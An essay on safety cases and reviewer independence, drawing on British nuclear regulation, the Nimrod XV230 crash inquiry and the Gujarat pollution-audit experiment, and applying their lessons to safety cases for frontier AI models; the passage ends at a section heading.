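# Who writes, reviews and approves the safety case for an AI system

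## What a safety case is, who works on it, and what makes a reviewer independent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Whoever builds or runs the system normally writes the case, and someone else reads it before deciding whether to license, buy or switch on the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to oil platforms, railways, military equipment, hospitals and driverless cars. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, now include them in their safety policies.

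Regulators used to tell a plant's owner how to design it and then check that the owner had complied. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that this gave owners little reason to work out for themselves whether the plant was safe. A safety case requires the owner to do that work and argue that the system is safe, and the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. The paper also reports that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do. Critics complain that safety cases give false comfort, because a good one is hard to write and review. It therefore matters who writes the argument, and whether anyone has the standing to tell the author that it fails.

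### The parts, and a small example

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objectives define "safe enough", and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence is the tests, analyses and records that the arguments rely on. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the same core structure but calls its parts claim, argument and evidence.

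In this invented example, a company wants to offer an AI assistant to anyone with a free online account. Its safety case uses numbers from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, who presented the sketch only as an illustration and did not claim it was sound.

- Top claim: for the next year, offering this version of the assistant through free accounts does not create an unacceptable risk of a biological attack. "Unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
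  - Capability claim: the model cannot give an untrained person help beyond a "red line", a level that a panel of biologists judged dangerous. Evidence: the record of the panel's consultation, with names and results; a report on the company's own tests; a report by outside red-teamers, people whom the company hired to coax dangerous answers out of the model.
  - Margin claim: no improvement likely within the year will carry the model over the line. Evidence: the same tests on a version with better prompts, better tools and extra training worth a tenth of the original computing; a forecast from past trends.

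If both sub-claims hold, the model stays below the red line for a year, but it does not follow that the risk stays below one in ten million. That conclusion needs a separate argument about how many people would attempt an attack and how far the model's weaker help would take them. No test can replace this argument, because to support so small a number from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, the company would need about thirty million years of operation without an attack. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a developer to justify its thresholds as well as show that the model falls below them. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI example that omits such an argument and bases the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence.

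The evidence also has a weakness, because the company ran the same tests for both sub-claims. If the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability, both sub-claims lose their support. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act through physical machines, warns against pooling evidence without looking for common causes of failure. Reviewers call a specific doubt like this a defeater, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a diagram of Google DeepMind's case with defeaters marked on it.

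### From plan to retirement

ONR expects a valid safety case at every stage of a nuclear plant's life, because a company that starts its case just before launch can only report on a design it has already fixed. ONR describes seven typical stages, from early design to clearing the site, which owners may merge or split. These stages can also be applied to the AI assistant, though they don't fit it exactly.

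A safety case starts with a plan, which ONR calls a safety case strategy. The plan sets out a schedule, a structure for the documents and a way to track assumptions. The owner also decides at this point how much the safety case must show before each later stage begins. An AI company would set its risk threshold, choose its reviewer and decide what access the reviewer gets before anyone has results to defend.

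During design the author writes a preliminary case. For a reactor, it identifies the main hazards, sets the safety criteria and outlines how the design will meet them. ONR accepts that much of this is intention. The decision whether to go on to detailed design and construction depends on this case. The AI equivalent is the decision whether to begin a large training run, and on what terms. Feakins and colleagues give the example of changing the training methods to limit what a model can do with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that first considers biological risks after the training run has lost some of its options for limiting them this way.

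The full case comes before use and covers the system as built. ONR wants the owner to confirm the operating limits, check that earlier assumptions still hold, and list anything it cannot yet demonstrate, with reasons for going ahead. Someone then decides whether to start the plant or release the assistant.

Once the system is running, the case should set out what limits staff must respect, what they must maintain and what they must watch. Many cases evidently don't do this. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced simpler guidance meant to turn them back into documents that operators use, rather than paperwork for the regulator. Owners must also review the whole case periodically and judge whether the plant is fit to run until the next review. ONR wants a robust justification for any gap longer than ten years. That interval suits a reactor,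 but in the AI safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the allowance for better prompts and tools covers one year, and the developer must prepare a new case once the model has used up its margin.

Changes and incidents force a revision sooner. A plant modification, an equipment failure or a better understanding of a fault can undermine an old argument, and ONR expects immediate action on a major shortfall even if a review is still under way. For the assistant, the trigger might be a new tool, further training, or a user who extracts instructions that testers had concluded users could not obtain. The company has to decide whether its earlier approval still covers the system and whether to restrict access in the meantime. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends naming in advance the changes and observations that call for restriction or revalidation. This seems wise, because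 the people who would have to declare the approval void after an incident often want to keep the system running.

Retiring a system needs its own safety argument. A nuclear operator justifies the hazards that remain after shutdown, then the dismantling, then the state of the cleared site. ONR notes that at some facilities, such as radioactive waste stores, ceasing operation does not remove most of the hazard. AI models are somewhat similar, because withdrawing an assistant leaves its weights, the file of numbers that make up the trained model. Someone must decide whether to delete that file and, if not, who will guard it.

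Feakins and colleagues complain that work on frontier AI has adopted only the middle of this sequence. They say developers argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made over years, with testing as just one step. The criticism is fair for most of the literature they survey. It is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who use release as their main example but also describe cases that begin before development and continue through the system's life.

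### The people involved

A safety case's author usually works for the developer or operator. In British nuclear law, licence condition 14, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces, requires the site's licensee to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases from design to decommissioning. The licensee may put a named "safety case owner" in charge and buy analysis from contractors, but it must understand that analysis and remains legally responsible. ONR also expects the licensee to disclose any significant use of AI in drafting the text or compiling the arguments, a practice that AI developers have more reason than most to adopt.

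A subject-matter expert produces or judges particular claims, as the biologists in the example do for the capability claim. The independent reviewer judges the case but did not produce it and does not depend on the people who did. The approver accepts the remaining risk and allows the system to be used. The regulator sets requirements and inspects, and in nuclear power, rail and offshore oil it must also approve the case before granting a licence.

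Buhl and colleagues gave an early account of how these roles could fit together for frontier AI. The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and decision-makers such as a board or a regulator act on it. Their summary has an independent third party, such as an outside auditor, do the review, but the body of the paper allows an internal or external reviewer and notes that the reviewer and the decision-maker are sometimes the same. For a company that regulates itself, they suggest that a dedicated team write the case, an internal team evaluate and approve it, and senior management decide. The reviewer could therefore be an outside auditor or a colleague of the people who wrote the case, and the two are hardly interchangeable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) limits reviewers to government bodies or accredited third parties, and adds a registry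 where agencies can find the versions that passed.

### What an expert's signature commits the expert to

An attestation is a named person's signed statement that a claim has adequate support, within that person's competence. Under the ethics code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), engineers may not sign documents on subjects outside their competence. One engineer may sign for an entire project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical segment sign that segment. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 6735.5*, a registered engineer who uses the word "certify" expresses a professional opinion and gives no warranty or guarantee. Similarly, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for conformity checks, notes that an organisation's formal statement of conformity does not in itself provide a legal guarantee.

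Suppose one of the biologists signs the capability claim. By signing, the biologist states that they have read the test results and the red-team report, are competent to judge them, and honestly believe this evidence supports the claim for this version of the model. The signature does not cover the margin claim, because that is a forecast about AI progress, on which a biologist has no special expertise. It also does not cover the top claim or the decision to release the model. If an attack happens anyway, the biologist may have been wrong or careless, but never promised that no attack would occur.

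The American rules bind licensed engineers, and a biologist who reads a chatbot's answers is usually not one. An AI company that wants signatures of this kind therefore has to state in the attestation which version and evidence the signature covers, and which questions the signer did not consider.

### Three kinds of independence

The National Academies, in a 1993 study of Space Shuttle software, called independence the most misunderstood feature of independent checking. They split it into technical, managerial and financial independence, and NASA uses the same three. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers set out definitions in the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, its standard for checking that software meets its requirements and suits its purpose. (The current edition, which IEEE (2025) published in August 2025, covers hardware and whole systems as well.)

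Technical independence, as IEEE (2005) defines it, means the reviewers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem, because people close to a design overlook its subtle errors. They use their own tools, or test any they share with the developer. Managerial independence means a separate organisation runs the review. It chooses what to examine, how and when, and sends its findings to management without first clearing them with the developers. Financial independence means the developers do not control the review's budget, so they cannot cut off its funding halfway through.

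IEEE grades five common arrangements by how much of each they preserve.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation reviews | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: the reviewers report to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated: a separate organisation works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
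| Internal: the developer's own staff, preferably from outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded: the developer's own staff, working alongside the project team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE associates the classical form with software whose failure could kill, and other safety standards also require more independence as the risk rises. At AI companies, "embedded" can mean an outsider who works inside the firm, which is closer to IEEE's integrated form than to its embedded form.

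The modified arrangement shows how a reviewer can have one kind of independence and lack another. Suppose the AI company hires an outside laboratory to review the assistant's safety case. Nobody at the laboratory worked on the model, and its fee comes from a budget that the board set up and the development division does not control. But the laboratory reports to the head of model development, who chooses which results it sees and when it must finish. The laboratory is technically and financially independent, but not managerially independent. Even if it reviews everything it receives very well, it may never learn of a red-team exercise that went badly.

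A second vocabulary sorts reviews by the reviewer's relation to the product. ISO/IEC defines a first-party review as one carried out by the product's provider, and a second-party review as one carried out by someone with a user's interest in the product. A third-party reviewer is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An outside body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still performs a first-party review, and a laboratory that takes instructions from the head of development comes close to this. ISO/IEC lists regulators that protect consumers and the public as examples of second parties, because they represent the users.

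ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from someone else's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A rival AI company would be an independent reviewer of the assistant, but few people would consider it impartial.

### Who answers for each task

None of these labels specifies who must do what on a given project. Many organisations use a responsibility matrix to do so, most often a RACI matrix, named after its four entries. In NHS Education for Scotland's *RACI matrix*, one or more people are responsible (R) for doing the work, and the person accountable (A) has final ownership or approval. Others are consulted (C) for their views or informed (I) of the outcome. The procedure in the University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* is to list the tasks in order down the side and the roles along the top, fill in the cells, check that every task has someone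 responsible and someone accountable, remove any second A for a task, and agree the result with everyone concerned.

For the assistant, a short matrix might look like this.

| Task | Safety lead (author) | Biologist (expert) | Laboratory's lead reviewer | Chief executive (approver) | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the safety case | A, R | C | I | I | – |
| Attest to the capability claim | C | A, R | I | I | – |
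| Review the case | C | C | A, R | I | – |
| Accept the remaining risk and release | C | I | C | A, R | I |
| Watch for changes and reopen the case | A, R | C | I | I | I |

University of Oxford (2020) allows only one accountable person or role (A) per task, while NHS Education for Scotland says there should "normally" be one. The release row shows the reason for this limit. If the safety lead and the chief executive were both accountable, each could take the other's consent as a sign that someone had dealt with the awkward red-team report. If they disagreed, neither could settle the matter, and after an attack each could blame the other. A task can have several Rs because sharing the work doesn't cause these problems.

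Who gets the A matters as much as how many people get one. Under Oxford's rules, the people responsible for a task answer directly to the person accountable for it. If the company had given the A for the review to its head of model development, the matrix would have ended the laboratory's managerial independence.

RACI was not designed for safety cases, and it fits experts badly. Oxford's guide lists experts as "consulted", which understates the role of a biologist who signs a claim and answers for the opinion. Giving the attestation its own row in the RACI chart solves this. Essex mentions a variant, RACI-VS, which adds letters for a verifier and a signatory.

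The example also assumes a country where the company needs no licence to release the assistant. Where a licence is required, deciding whether to grant it is an additional task, for which the regulator is accountable. The chief executive is still accountable for accepting the risk.

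## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and the failure of its independent review

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), refuelled from a tanker over southern Afghanistan. Soon afterwards the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning almost together. They turned for Kandahar and sent a mayday. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet, according to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). All 14 people aboard died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach in flight and had no automatic fire suppression.

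Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, spent two years investigating the loss for the Defence Secretary and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, names an overflow during refuelling as the most likely source of the fuel that caught fire on a hot-air duct in a bay beside one of the tanks. The duct dated from about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had increased the danger.

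The Nimrod also had a safety case, finished in 2005, meant to find hazards of this kind. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash.

### Who did what, from 2001 to 2005

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote the first two of the safety case's three phases. The customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, managed the fleet. It approved BAE's work and then carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser.

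The project team's head of air vehicle handed work on the safety case "wholesale" to a civilian safety manager who lacked the experience to run it and had little supervision, according to The Independent's account of the Review, *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. The team also left out the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had taken part and that very few there knew the safety case existed.

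BAE had to list the ways in which the aircraft could fail dangerously, judge how serious each one was, and show what kept it under control. When the company handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards still had the status "Open" and 30% were "Unclassified". For many of the open hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. Some hazards were both open and unclassified, including H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot-air duct.

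BAE had listed the duct fire as a numbered hazard but had not properly assessed it, so Haddon-Cave's statement that the safety case "missed the key dangers" is slightly imprecise. Because the hazard was listed, a reviewer could have objected without any special insight into Nimrod fuel systems, just by reading the reports and asking why a catastrophic fire hazard had no classification.

At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task. Nobody asked how much remained open, and Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose it. QinetiQ sent a representative to the critical meeting without an adequate briefing. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports, which broke the regulations and standards of the time. The project team also signed, without reading the reports carefully. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said the signing took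 place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

In the third phase the project team classified the hazards that BAE had left over, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later admitted mistakes in the hazard assessment when he gave evidence at the inquest in Oxford. He said the team had graded an explosion in that bay "improbable", yet he also said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". If the design was that flawed, the team needed strong evidence for "improbable", and there was some evidence against it. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

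### Three organisations and one opinion

Many of the people involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They saw the safety case as a written record of a known fact, so it didn't seem to need much checking.

Each organisation could also rely on another. The project team had hired the original manufacturer, and in his 2013 speech Haddon-Cave said the idea that an owner who did this could relax was an untested assumption. QinetiQ accepted BAE's account of its own work, so its signature gave the project team what looked like a second opinion but was still BAE's. The signatures therefore had a common cause of failure, as two claims do when they rest on the same test.

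QinetiQ was separate from BAE but much closer to the customer, the Ministry of Defence. The National Audit Office's *The Privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) describes how the company was formed from the Ministry's research agency. The Register (2007) quoted the auditors' finding that the Ministry still supplied about 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006, mostly without competition, and had kept 19% of the shares. An adviser in that position may hesitate to tell its biggest customer that a project needs to be redone. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the revenue figure comes from two years after the handover. Haddon-Cave described QinetiQ's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant", which is as consistent with carelessness as with a wish to please the customer.

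Confusion over who was responsible for reviewing the safety case was a more mundane fault, but it may have mattered more. The project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, and QinetiQ, which had the title of independent adviser, never clarified its role. QinetiQ's technical assurance manager was supposed to stop the company from signing anything it shouldn't, but he failed to do so.

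The approver was also under strain. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, describes a Ministry that was reorganising almost continuously while its logistics branch tried to cut costs by 20%. One of these changes removed a tier of senior oversight above the project team's leader, who said he felt "abandoned". Haddon-Cave accepted that the pressure partly explained the team's failures but did not think it excused them.

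### The diagnosis and the remedies

Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had gone wrong, and he listed a dozen faults, several of them about who wrote the cases. Project teams routinely bought safety cases from consultants who had little practical knowledge of the equipment and might never have seen it. The consultants tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. The Nimrod case took four years and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a summary by an air safety consultancy.

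The presumption that the Nimrod was safe also weakened the safety case. An author who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe will look for supporting evidence, and thirty years of flying provides plenty. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not. Under that approach, an unresolved fire hazard would be one of the main findings, but the people preparing the Nimrod case treated it as a leftover task.

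He also complained of paperwork in place of analysis. Authors wrote at great length and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, while auditors focused more on whether the authors had followed the procedure than on whether the argument was right. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard a similar complaint from a former railway inspector, who said that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started.

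Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but change who wrote them. The services and their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise document for its whole life, backed by one register of risks. He proposed calling it a "Risk Case", so that authors would stop assuming the aircraft was safe. He would define it as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). The existing definition asked for a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case", which tends to encourage long documents.

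He also recommended clearly identified duty holders in the front-line commands. A duty holder is a named person who is personally accountable for the risk to life from an activity. On the Nimrod, the people who accepted the risk ran a support organisation that had to deliver savings. His recommendation would give that decision to someone responsible for the crews who fly.

The case for duty holders seems to me stronger than the case for in-house authorship, at least on the evidence of the Nimrod.

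The 2017 speech describes the safety case as "entirely outsourced", but the Ministry's own project team carried out the third phase. BAE had left the classification of hazard H73 open, and the Ministry's team wrongly classed it as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave could reply, correctly, that the team had no operators with it, but then the remedy is to include operators, and who employs the team matters less. His plan also had the regulator own each Risk Case. This is hard to reconcile with his demand for independence in regulation and auditing, because a regulator is badly placed to reject a document it owns.

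### Replies from those he criticised

The companies' first public replies were short. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, BAE said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and promised to learn from it.

BAE had some grounds for disputing where the fuel came from. Investigators photographed the crash site and recovered recording equipment, but enemy presence forced them to cut their work short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave himself ranked three possible sources by likelihood. But he had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and all three sources would have put fuel in the same bay. The uncertainty also doesn't excuse the safety case, because BAE handed it over without properly assessing a catastrophic hazard,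 whatever caused the crash two years later.

BAE's chief airworthiness engineer told the inquiry that he had kept only a "top level" eye on the project. Haddon-Cave rejected this and found him "clearly very much hands-on".

*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's website, raises a different objection by tracing the Ministry's airworthiness failures to a 1987 supply policy, a decade before the cuts that Haddon-Cave emphasised. If that is right, he misjudged when and why the Ministry's safety system deteriorated, but his account of who signed which documents, and what they had read, would be unaffected.

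### What changed afterwards

The Ministry apologised on the day of publication, and the government later accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations. It set up a regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010, which issued its rules in August 2011.

The name "Risk Case" does not seem to have lasted. The current guidance from the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, is *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual of air system *safety cases*. It includes a framework for checking them and a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. One of the five facets in its model is confidence in the safety case itself. The people at the 2004 handover never seriously asked whether they could have that confidence in the Nimrod safety case.

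The Ministry of Defence also has a general safety case procedure, which deals separately with review by the project and its safety panel, approval within the project, and approval outside it. The outside approval is most relevant to the Nimrod's problem, because one team commissioned the work, approved it and wrote the last part. The procedure also covers what to do if a safety case concludes that the system is not safe enough. The Ministry's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires each project to keep a record of what it decided about its hazards, when and why. A team that classed H73 as "Tolerable" today would have to record its reasons where a reviewer could find them.

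These rules are sensible, but QinetiQ had already broken the rules of its own day when it signed. The consultancy Aerossurance also questioned how much had improved since 2006. It notes that the RAF grounded its Sentry radar aircraft in 2016 over electrical wiring. At an engineering seminar the following year, participants discussed poor wiring maintenance and the use of safety reports to intimidate managers. Aerossurance did praise the action that the Sentry's new airworthiness authority and safety advisers had taken.

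### What one accident can show about independence

The Nimrod example shows that a safety case can be unsound even when a separate organisation has signed it. The reviewer has to read the safety case, and someone has to check that this happens.

It is much harder to work out from one accident how far a lack of independence was to blame. The author concealed gaps, the adviser did not read the reports, the approver was distracted and the operators were absent, and Haddon-Cave could not rerun the project changing only the adviser's independence. Inquiries also follow disasters. He found the same faults in many other military safety cases, and most of that equipment presumably never killed anyone through a hazard its authors had missed, so we can't tell from the faults alone how likely a disaster is. Hindsight also makes H73 stand out more than it did in 2004, when it was one of many open hazards.

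It is also hard to conclude from the Nimrod's history that outside reviewers are better than in-house ones. In 1998 an in-house review team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that falling staff numbers and experience threatened the fleet's safety. The team had looked hard at the problem but could not get anyone to act, and officials dismissed its report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The outside adviser on the safety case had the standing to stop the sign-off but did not examine the work. Researchers would have to compare many otherwise similar reviews to find out whether reviewers report more honestly when someone other than the organisation under review chooses and pays them.

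## The Gujarat audit experiment: what changes when the audited firm no longer chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists worked for two years with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported their experiment in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half of a group of factories under the usual audit rules. For the other half, they changed who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether anyone checked the auditor's figures.

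A pollution audit is much simpler than a safety case. The auditor takes samples from a plant's wastewater and chimney and reports whether the readings are within the legal limits. Someone else can take the samples again, so the researchers could check whether the auditors were honest.

### How the audits normally worked

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an outside audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, then sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The auditors had technical independence in IEEE's terms, because they had no part in running the plant, but they had no financial independence.

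The court had foreseen this conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false figures.

Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and the prices suggested the same. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) to carry out. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples.

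### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 stayed under the existing rules.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer choose a lenient one or drop one who reported bad news. The auditor's fee came from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. It was a flat 45,000 rupees whatever the findings, enough to pay for the sampling and leave a small profit.

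The researchers also sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "backchecks" were unannounced, typically came about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Auditors knew how likely a backcheck was but not when it would happen. In the first year the researchers set no penalty for readings that poorly matched the backchecks, though auditors may have feared losing their place in the scheme.

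In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

### What the auditors reported, and what the backchecks found

To judge the ordinary audits, the researchers needed true values for those plants too, so near the end of the second year they sent the same colleges, again unannounced, to a sample of plants in both groups. Auditors in the ordinary system had no warning that this might happen, and the researchers did not pass those results to the regulator.

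| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| False "compliant" readings, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

The first row is the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit, minus the share that were within it in the backchecks. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

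Emissions vary from day to day, and a plant that knows the audit date can run its filters properly for the audit, so a mismatch at one plant does not prove that the auditor lied. But plants in the new system also knew their audit dates, and the gap between audit and backcheck readings was much smaller there. For particulates, the dust from boiler chimneys, auditors in the ordinary system reported 7% of plants over the limit, while backchecks found 59% over it. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest this happened because writing down a figure just inside the limit was cheaper than measuring.

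The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, so the new system did not simply attract better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This comparison uses only the auditors' own reports. A version that also used the backchecks found a difference in the same direction, but the result was less certain because it had far fewer readings.

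### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Emissions were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread) lower at plants under the new system than at the others. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191.

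A plant could cut its pollution a good deal and still exceed the legal limits, and the share of readings within those limits hardly rose. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Its estimated size depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

The regulator's penalties help explain the pattern, because an honest report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

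J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, later claimed in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that plants cut air and water pollutants by 28%. The journal article does not give that figure, and its estimate for air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment measured only the combined effect of the four changes. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers doubted that some of them would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, paying from a pool would not stop them from picking a lenient one. Without backchecks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and report as before. Under random assignment at the old prices, auditors' fees would not have covered the cost of sampling.

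The experiment gives weaker evidence on two of the parts. At the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers introduced that pay for everyone in the new system at once, so something else might have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants after a backcheck at one of them, presumably because they realised the others could be backchecked too.

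Both findings are about checking, and neither shows the effect of only taking away a plant's choice of auditor. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors who depend on their clients can misreport on a large scale, and that independence together with checking removes most of the problem. It is much weaker evidence that financial independence alone would do the same.

*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian mayors chose the auditors of their towns' accounts until a 2011 reform introduced random selection. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, each town switched when its current auditor's term ran out, while the rest of the reform package took effect at once. This let Vannutelli compare towns that had switched with towns still waiting. Random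 assignment improved towns' surpluses and debt repayments, most of all where auditors had been at greatest risk of capture. These financial results don't directly show that the auditors' reports became more truthful. The benefits also grew with the auditor's expertise, which is a problem for any scheme that picks reviewers by lot.

### Use in India

Gujarat adopted much of the reform. J-PAL reports that since March 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the match. Plants still pay the auditors, but at a fixed price. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, attributes the adoption partly to local conditions: courts already supervised pollution control, industry and auditors agreed that the old audits were failing, and the regulator had been involved from the start.

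India's environment ministry issued national audit rules on 29 August 2025. The rules provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

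### What carries over to AI

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* calls it "reasonable to assume" that adapted versions of the reform would work in other audit markets. The economists are more cautious in their own article, warning that the findings may not apply to other sectors. AI companies mostly choose their outside evaluators and often pay them, so the conflict of interest is similar. But the Gujarat reform included backchecks, which many claims in an AI safety case don't allow.

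In the invented example of the AI assistant, a second laboratory could rerun the tests behind the capability claim on the same version of the model. The margin claim forecasts a year of improvements, so the laboratory could check it only after that year, during which the public would already have been using the assistant. No test could check the top claim, with its one-in-ten-million threshold.

Even rerunning the tests is harder than resampling wastewater. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, reports that small differences in how testers run an evaluation, or in which model version they test, can change the results substantially. Published reports often omit details another tester would need to repeat the evaluation. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors and the backcheckers followed the same standard procedures.

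Without true values to check a review against, nobody can pay a reviewer for accuracy. A regulator could pay for agreement with a second reviewer, but both reviewers can make the same mistake, and a reviewer who noticed a danger that the other had missed would lose the bonus.

The Gujarat auditors also had a known way to get the right answer, though they often didn't use it. Even an honest reviewer of an AI system may have no method that would reveal the danger. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, want evaluators to say so when no validated method exists for a question.

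Some of a reviewer's work can still be checked. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, and a second reviewer could have discovered that without knowing whether the aircraft was safe. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body inspect the most consequential evaluations and a random sample of others, and make evaluators redo unsupported work at their own expense. For many safety claims, such inspections are probably the closest anyone can get to a backcheck.

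### Proposals for AI auditing, and objections

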